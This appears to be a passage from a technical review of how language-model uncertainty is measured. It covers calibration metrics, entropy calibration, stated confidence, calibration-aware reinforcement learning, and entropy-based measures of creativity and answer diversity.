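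Checking claims against outside sources is the only one of these approaches that can catch an error all the models share. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting a response into individual claims and checking each against search results or a database, or with a proof checker if the claim is mathematical. They report no experiments testing how well this works. For code, the equivalent is running tests, although Rathnasuriya and Yang note that tests can be incomplete or expensive.

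Checking answers against a correct source can still miss errors if the comparison is poor. Liu used a small entailment model to compare answers with TruthfulQA's reference answers and detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.582. The AUROC was 0.678 on the question categories where token entropy did worst, so the two methods partly complemented each other.

Sources can also prevent errors if the model receives them before it answers. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, Liu found that supplying relevant passages raised the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.12 to 0.78 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Looking up passages only when the model seems uncertain would save effort, but token entropy was no better than guessing at predicting which questions would benefit (AUROC 0.485).

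## Calibration, and why entropy does not measure it

A method can rank answers well, and so have a high AUROC, even if its scores are useless as probabilities. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer usually needs a probability. **Calibration** is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence falls short.

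Researchers measure a model's confidence by the probability of its answer tokens, the share of sampled answers that agree, or the percentage the model states when asked. The same model can be calibrated on one of these measures and badly overconfident on another.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

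| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. Over the 100 answers the score is

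(45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.222.

Lower is better for both measures. Unlike the Brier score, the ECE depends on the choice of bins. But the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always 50% confident scores a poor 0.25.

### Why entropy and calibration are independent

Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, whereas calibration compares those probabilities with what turns out to be right. The two can therefore occur in any combination. Here are four imaginary models answering questions with two options:

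| Confidence in the chosen answer | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.688 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.29 | 0.294 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.010 |

The model that gives 50% to everything has the highest possible entropy and perfect calibration. The model that is 99% sure but right only 70% of the time has low entropy and poor calibration. The other two rows have nearly the same entropies as these, but there the high-entropy model is poorly calibrated and the low-entropy model is well calibrated.

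When there are more than two options, entropy doesn't determine a model's confidence in its top answer, or vice versa. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats if one rival gets the rest, and 1.84 nats if ten rivals share it equally. If the top answer is right half the time, the model's confidence is calibrated in both cases. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which belongs to a question, from confidence, which belongs to a particular answer. Entropy measures uncertainty in this sense, while calibration is a property of confidence.

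Entropy can still be converted into a calibrated probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns any score into a probability of being right, using answers that people or programs have already graded. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applies this method to several uncertainty signals, then rewrites responses with matching hedging phrases. Uncertainty over meanings improved calibration the most on all three benchmarks. The calibration comes from the graded answers, because the same entropy could correspond to a different accuracy for another model or kind of question.

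### Calibration without discrimination

All four imaginary models have an AUROC of 0.5, because each gives every answer the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero just by always reporting its overall accuracy. **Discrimination**, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, requires confidence that varies.

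Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions and always states 75%. Its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.188. Another model states 90% on half the questions and 60% on the other half, and is right at those rates, so its overall accuracy is also 75%. Its ECE is also 0, but its AUROC is 0.70 and its Brier score is 0.165. Only the second model's stated confidence helps a user choose which answers to check.

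Temperature scaling improves calibration without improving discrimination much, if at all, and it can raise or lower entropy. Developers take questions with known answers, find the temperature at which confidence best matches accuracy, and apply it to new questions. For the model that is 99% sure and right 70% of the time, a temperature of 5.4 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.70. The ECE falls from 0.29 to 0 and the entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.611 nats, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. The model that is 55% sure and right 95% of the time needs a temperature of about 0.07, which lowers its entropy from 0.688 to 0.199 nats.

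When each question has two options, temperature scaling never changes how answers to different questions rank by confidence. With more options it can change that ranking somewhat, although each question's top answer stays the same. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes the method as imposing calibration from outside, and a temperature fitted to one kind of question may be wrong for another.

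### Entropy calibration

In one sense of calibration, entropy is itself the thing to calibrate. Braverman and colleagues introduced this idea in 2020, and Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied how it changes with model size. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on real text:

−Σ p(y) ln p(y) = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y).

Here y runs over complete texts, p is the model's distribution, p* is the distribution of human text, and both sides are averaged over prompts. The left side is the average surprisal the model assigns to text it generates. The right side, which Tomov and colleagues call total uncertainty, is the average surprisal it assigns to human-written text. In the earlier diabetes example, the model's entropy was 0.325 nats and its log loss was 0.765, so it had too little entropy.

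Text with too little entropy tends to be repetitive, and text with too much tends to be incoherent. But entropy calibration doesn't guarantee a good model. A model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies the equation exactly, because every text has the same surprisal, but it produces gibberish. The equation also describes an average over prompts, so it doesn't show whether any particular answer is right.

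Base models tend to have too much entropy in long texts because their errors accumulate. A model is trained to predict each token from real text, but during generation it predicts each token from text it wrote itself. One odd token makes the context less like the training data, which makes the next prediction worse. In theory, even if a model is close to the true distribution at each step, the gap between its entropy and its log loss can grow with the square root of the number of tokens generated.

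Cao and colleagues use a simplified model to predict whether more training data would help. In this model, generation goes off track when it produces a token that appeared only once in the training data. Token frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the chance of producing such a rare token at each step is proportional to

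m^(1/α − 1).

Human text has an α close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly lowers the chance, because the added text keeps introducing new rare tokens. At α = 1.1, ten times as much data lowers the chance by 19%. Code has fewer rare tokens, and at its measured α of 1.5, the same increase in data lowers the chance by 54%.

Experiments on base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, roughly matched this prediction. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. Their log loss on real text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the text they generated kept rising. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, a model ten times larger had about 26% less calibration error on the articles and stories and about 55% less on code. In the older families, size made almost no difference on the articles and stories.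 Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the link between α and the rate of improvement is tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

People still get long, coherent texts from language models because sampling settings and tuning reduce the entropy. But lowering the temperature or using an instruction-tuned model also raised the log loss on human text, meaning the model gave less probability to what people actually write. Some of the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

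Cao and colleagues prove that a model's entropy can, in principle, be calibrated without raising its log loss, provided that another model can accurately predict the entropy of the text still to come. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose that token. It is impractical as described because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

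*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) introduces a practical approximation that looks only a few tokens ahead. It multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(−αH), where H is the expected entropy of the next few tokens and α is now a constant fitted to reference text. Bounds on H let the program skip most candidates. With a lookahead of four tokens, entropy stayed much closer to its target than with top-k or nucleus sampling. The method correctly answered 85.4% of a sample of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% when the model always chose its most likely token. But all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/82, which suggests a sample of 82 problems and a difference of only five answers.

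### Semantic calibration

Base models are well calibrated on short answers, which give errors little room to accumulate. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. The most common meaning is the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the model's semantic confidence. In the earlier example, the answer was Canberra in six of ten samples, so the semantic confidence is 0.6. A model is **semantically calibrated** if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 60% of its answers with confidence 0.6 are right.

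Base models train only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why they should have this property. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it in three steps:

1. If a model is semantically miscalibrated, a simple change would reduce its loss. Suppose its top answer has a confidence of 70% on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting probability from that answer to the others until its confidence is 60% would save 0.023 nats per question on average.
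2. Training minimizes this loss, so it should already have made any such change that is easy to learn.
3. The change is easy to learn if the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. It writes one token at a time, so it must start shifting probability from the first token.

For this, the model only needs to predict which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no change of the kind in step 1 would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs for the other two steps.

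The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning or RLVR, because these methods maximize a reward instead of matching the frequencies in text. It also doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons before answering, because the model often can't predict its answer before generating the reasoning.

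More than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, supported these predictions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and neither size nor accuracy made a clear difference. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one series based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example responses left the model fairly well calibrated, but adding DPO made its calibration much worse. This series is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison between a base model and a finished chat model, which usually differ by several kinds of training.

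Reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. If 60% of a model's solutions to each problem reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question. The easier this distribution was to learn, the better calibrated the model was.

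Semantic calibration helps explain why semantic entropy can detect errors in base models. If answers that appear in a smaller share of samples are right less often, disagreement among the samples is a sign that an answer may be wrong. However, calibration is an average over questions, so even a calibrated model can give some wrong answers consistently. The theory also excludes datasets that differ systematically from the training text, such as TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions.

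### From GPT-4 to later models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early source for the finding that tuning damages calibration. Later papers cite it as evidence that base models assign well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options and that tuned models don't. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open models and begun to separate the causes.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It also tested the tuned models with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also improved, but the models' confidence rose by more than the improvement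 justified.

The next table gives the ECE for three sources of confidence. Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to each option's letter. P(True) is the probability it gives, when asked, that a proposed answer is true. The stated percentage is the confidence it writes down for a proposed answer. The tuned models used the chat format.

| ECE | Answer probability, base | Answer probability, tuned | P(True), tuned | Stated percentage, tuned |
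|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 |

P(True) is better calibrated than the stated percentage for all six models, and answer probability is better calibrated than P(True) for five of them. This conflicts with a 2023 finding, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their probabilities.

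Part of the difference may come from the test. The models had to judge all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that was certain that every option was correct would have an ECE of 0.75, and several of the ECEs for stated percentages are close to that. Answer probabilities have an advantage because they must add up to 1 across the options, whereas a model judging each option separately can call all four true.

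Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers either in the model's reply or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's reply, by an average of 0.158 for P(True) and 0.181 for stated percentages. Moving the answer into the user's message is a simple change, and it lowered the ECE by 0.098 for P(True) and 0.179 for stated percentages.

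### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes only one response and works with any commercial model, but the quality of these estimates varies a great deal. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), tuned models answered 16% to 29% of ten-option MMLU-Pro questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

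A model's stated confidence can vary too little to separate right answers from wrong ones well. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Entropy computed from the token probabilities of a single response separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so it is more useful for ranking these models' answers, even though it is not a probability.

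Models may contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states encode a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy along one direction and stated confidence along another, nearly at right angles to the first. Reading that estimate and steering the stated confidence to match it reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

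Larger commercial models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words in books and facts nobody could look up. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

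The researchers conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The evidence is thin, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ties with the leader to three decimal places. A comparison with one human volunteer is more revealing. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7% confidence. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, but actually scored 0.105. The volunteer's confidence therefore contained more information than Gemini's about which answers were right, although one person and 200 questions are not enough to generalize from.

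### Training for calibrated confidence

Standard RLVR gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and the same penalty for a hesitant error as for a confident one. A **proper scoring rule** is a way of scoring confidence that makes it best, on average, to state one's true belief. The Brier score is proper. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected score is

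p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add this score to the usual reward in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With an honest q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

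The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it lacks this advantage. Under it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.3 − 0.611 = −0.311. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0, so the model could gain by giving up on hard questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

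| | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Answer probability was best at separating correct from incorrect answers on the familiar questions, but it was almost as badly calibrated as RLVR's stated confidence. RLCR did well on both measures, and its accuracy of 62.1% was close to RLVR's 63.0%. The reward affected calibration more than the extra reasoning did. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

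RLCR's main weakness is calibration on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE of 0.21 is still high. Models trained with it also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how models behave before this training, when the three reasoning models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never states a low confidence rarely learns when to do so.

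To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on its own responses with corrected confidence values. Each value is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each value, and the model learns the reasoning only from correct responses.

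For Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR, this preparation lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. It raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on general questions. It also improved both measures for four other training methods. Without reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning reduced the original model's ECE on general questions from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

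Developers can also train the distribution of answers instead of a stated confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards each sampled response for a combination of correctness and agreement with the other samples. The aim is to make agreement between samples a reliable measure of confidence, though a user would still have to generate several responses to calculate it.

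## Entropy as a measure of creativity

Some researchers use entropy to measure creativity, since someone who asks for a story, a slogan or a research idea may want variety. When a question has one right answer, disagreement among a model's answers is a warning sign, so other researchers use the same formula to detect made-up facts.

Psychologists usually define creativity as producing ideas that are both novel and useful, or at least appropriate to the task. They distinguish divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, from convergent thinking, which selects and refines one that works. The Torrance tests, a standard set of creativity tests, score how many ideas a person has, how many categories the ideas cover, how unusual they are and how fully the person develops them.

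For language models, it helps to keep four properties apart:

- Variety is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ.
- Originality is how far an answer departs from what people have already produced.
- Collective variety is how much answers differ across models and users.
- Quality is how well an answer does what the user asked for.

The entropy of one model's answers measures only variety. Suppose a model responds ten times to "Write a metaphor about time":

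| Ten responses | Semantic entropy (nats) | Original | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different strings of random words | 2.30 | yes | no |
| Ten different well-known metaphors | 2.30 | no | yes |
| One brilliant new metaphor, ten times | 0 | yes | yes |
| "Time is a river", ten times | 0 | no | passable |

A user who wants one good metaphor should prefer the third set, which has zero entropy. At the other extreme, a program that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 writes gibberish, but its token entropy is ln 200,000 = 12.2 nats, the maximum for that vocabulary.

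### Semantic entropy as divergent creativity

The most developed attempt to measure creativity with entropy comes from Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. They split creativity into a divergent part, which they measure with semantic entropy, and a convergent part, which language models judge. The procedure builds each solution one step at a time:

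1. The model samples ten candidates for the next step at temperature 1.
2. A small entailment model groups the candidates by meaning, and the program computes the semantic entropy of the groups.
3. The program adds the most probable continuation to the solution and returns to the first step until the solution is complete.
4. The average entropy over all steps is the score for divergent creativity. Three language-model agents then discuss the finished solution and decide whether it meets criteria such as feasibility.

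The researchers used 300 problems from each of three domains. In MacGyver problems, the model has to use everyday objects in unconventional ways. In HypoGen problems, it receives an accepted assumption in a research field and a new approach that challenges it, and has to write a line of reasoning from one to the other. In BookMIA problems, it has to write a story that connects a given opening to a given ending.

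To compare the scores with human judgement, three people looked at solutions by GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen3 32B to 50 MacGyver problems. For each pair of models, they chose the one that showed more divergent creativity. The table shows how well several measures agreed with the majority choice. Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure | What it compares | Kappa |
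|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | meanings | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity | embeddings | 0.49 |
| Distinct-1 | share of words that are unique | 0.37 |
| Self-BLEU | word sequences shared between samples | 0.35 |
| Distinct-2 | share of word pairs that are unique | 0.34 |

The instructions defined divergent creativity as "broader and more varied ideation", so the judges were rating variety. Their agreement with semantic entropy is evidence that it measures variety, but little evidence that it measures originality. Its lead over cosine similarity is also uncertain, because with 150 comparisons and evenly balanced choices, a difference of 0.07 in kappa amounts to about five comparisons. When the researchers instead averaged semantic entropy over five separate solutions per problem, which is closer to what the judges saw, kappa fell to 0.48.

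Tan, Choy and colleagues also tested originality separately, by having a language model rank finished solutions by novelty. Its rankings of 30 solutions had matched those of five people well (a rank correlation of 0.80). Semantic entropy correlated with judged novelty at 0.31 to 0.47 on MacGyver and 0.23 to 0.48 on the stories. Even the highest of these correlations explains less than a quarter of the variation in novelty ranks. Part of the correlation may come from differences between problems, since the judge compared solutions to different problems and some problems probably invite solutions that are both more varied and more unusual. Grouping by meaning did help, since the correlation between novelty and entropy over wordings ranged from −0.52 to 0.40.

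Semantic entropy rose with temperature but not with model size. These are some of the results on MacGyver, where the task score is the average share of solutions judged feasible, safe and effective:

| Model | Semantic entropy (nats) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna 33B | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |

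The researchers suggest that current training improves correctness without widening the range of ideas. However, the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show much widening. All 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19 nats, equivalent to seven to nine equally common ideas, and the maximum for ten samples is 2.30. On HypoGen, the researchers had to include the new approach in the prompt because otherwise nearly every candidate formed its own group.

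The table also shows why entropy alone cannot measure creativity. Vicuna 7B ties for the highest entropy of the 14 models but has the lowest task score, and the judges found almost none of its solutions effective.

A semantic entropy of 2.1 nats on a trivia question would be strong evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, but Tan, Choy and colleagues treat it here as a sign of creativity. They note that semantic entropy correlated only weakly with the task scores, between −0.27 and 0.21, and argue that the correlations should be strongly negative if it measured error. But the judges scored only the finished solution, which consists of the most probable steps. Nobody checked the other candidates, which make the entropy high. On MacGyver, none of the twelve correlations was positive. If a model proposes eight different ways to escape from a locked room, its entropy doesn't show whether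 it is being resourceful or guessing.

### What temperature does

Raising the temperature raises entropy, so if entropy measured creativity, text sampled at a higher temperature should be more creative. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) tested this by having 36 people rate stories that Llama 2 wrote from a single fixed prompt. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence.

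Newer experiments also find that temperature has small effects. *Recipes for Creativity* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in a system that generates ideas and uses a second model to select among them. Only one of ten comparisons with the highest temperature was statistically significant, a slightly lower originality score at 0.5, and one borderline result in ten could easily be chance. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025), which separates useful inventions from defective ones, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 slightly reduced both. DeepSeek-V3's rate of useful inventions fell from 13.4% to 12.4%, and GPT-4o mini's rate of defective ones fell from 5.0% to 4.5%.

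High temperatures have a clearer drawback. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) scores novelty and appropriateness separately in a word-association test. At high temperature, the trade-off between the two appeared stricter, and GPT-4 gave invalid answers to 68 of the 539 cues. The choice of model also affects such scores across temperatures. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gave models two word-association tests at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and found that the models' rankings hardly changed.

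Some sampling methods try to keep the benefits of a high temperature by limiting entropy. *Top-H Decoding* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2025) introduces a method that adds possible next tokens to a pool one at a time, starting with the most probable. It stops before the pool's entropy, calculated after rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1, would exceed a set fraction of the full distribution's entropy (0.4 by default). In the earlier example with Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the full entropy at temperature 1 was 0.83 nats, so the limit is 0.33. A pool of Canberra and Sydney would have an entropy of 0.58, so the method keeps only Canberra. It keeps more tokens when many are plausible, as at the start of a sentence in a story.

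Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on a set of general instructions, as judged by GPT-4o, by 34% with nucleus sampling but only 3.8% with top-H. This shows that limiting entropy protects quality, but not that the responses were more creative, since removing unlikely tokens also undoes part of the effect of the higher temperature.

Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, approaches the question from human writing. For any text, one can calculate the temperature at which a given model would have been most likely to produce it. These are the averages for 300 texts of each kind, using a Qwen3 base model:

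| Kind of text | Estimated temperature |
|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.10 |
| News | 1.10 |
| School mathematics problems | 1.09 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1.06 |
| Poetry | 1.01 |
| Python code | 0.92 |

Mikhaylovskiy contrasts jokes with code and concludes that creativity requires a flatter distribution. The results for other kinds of text contradict this, because the distributions for news and mathematics problems are as flat as the one for jokes, and the distribution for poetry is less flat than the one for Wikipedia.

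### Why tuned models give conventional answers

*The Alignment Tax* measured the loss of variety after tuning on factual questions, where it hides errors. In creative work the loss is itself the problem, because a user who asks for another joke may get the same one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the people who rate responses for preference tuning. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, which the researchers call typicality bias, the rating of a response y is roughly

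rating(y) = quality(y) + α ln p(y),

where p(y) is the probability the base model gives to the response and α is the strength of the bias. RLHF maximizes the rating minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any bias makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution just as a temperature of 1/γ would, so even perfect training on biased ratings would reduce variety. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 5, the tuned model tells them with probabilities of 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, and the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.31 nats.

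The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates probably reflect some real differences in quality, because a clearly written response can be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct.

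Tuning can also make a model unable to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. The scores of the top options sometimes differed by more than 14, giving odds of over a million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2. Yun, An and colleagues likewise found in *The Price of Format* that a high temperature did not restore variety in tuned models. They attribute part of the loss to the chat format's markers, which constrain what a model writes.

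Tuned models can also vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' output with that of target texts and finds that some models vary more than the target. Fine-tuning on examples could correct both too little and too much variety. For tasks with such a target, the aim is to match it, so higher entropy is not always better.

### Restoring variety

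Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several responses and their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, so it gives the most typical joke when asked for one but a varied set when asked for a distribution. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the average of ten attempts was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. When they asked directly for a state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

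In creative writing, the method raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and human ratings by 25.7% compared with a direct request. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and more capable models gained more. A user can increase variety further by asking only for responses with a probability below some threshold.

Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model produced when it could give up to 100. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them with GPT-4o and 92.4% with Llama 8B. The original verbalized sampling prompt, which also asks for probabilities, covered 77.6% and 89.3%. Listing facts differs from writing stories, so asking for probabilities could still help with creative work. A list mainly helps a person who reads all of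 it. To give different users different responses, a program has to pick from the list at random.

Developers can also change how they train a model. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), one method, DivPO, selects training examples to preserve rare but good responses, and another, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond differently depending on a special token in the prompt, so a program can request variety by changing the token. It evaluates variety and capability together because a method can easily improve one by sacrificing the other.

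### Counting distinct and useful answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) combines variety and quality in one score. It has 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways, such as "Tell me a riddle" or "What's the best car to get in 2023?" A model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and a trained classifier groups the answers. Two answers belong together if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other, so a story with the same plot and different character names doesn't count as new. This is a looser test of sameness than two-way entailment, which would separate the two stories. The paper gives the classifier's agreement with human labels as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

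The simpler of the two scores is the number of groups. The other, called utility, imagines a user who reads the answers in order and has an 80% chance of continuing after each one. It is

(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × u(i),

where u(i) is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier answer. Suppose every answer has a quality of 8. If all ten are different, the utility is 8. If only the first, second and fifth are new, it is 3.96, and if all ten are the same, it is 1.79.

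The benchmark tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. These are some of the results:

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B gives the most varied answers, but many of them are poor, and its utility is lower than Llama 3.1 8B's. A score based on variety alone would rank the 1B model above the 8B model.

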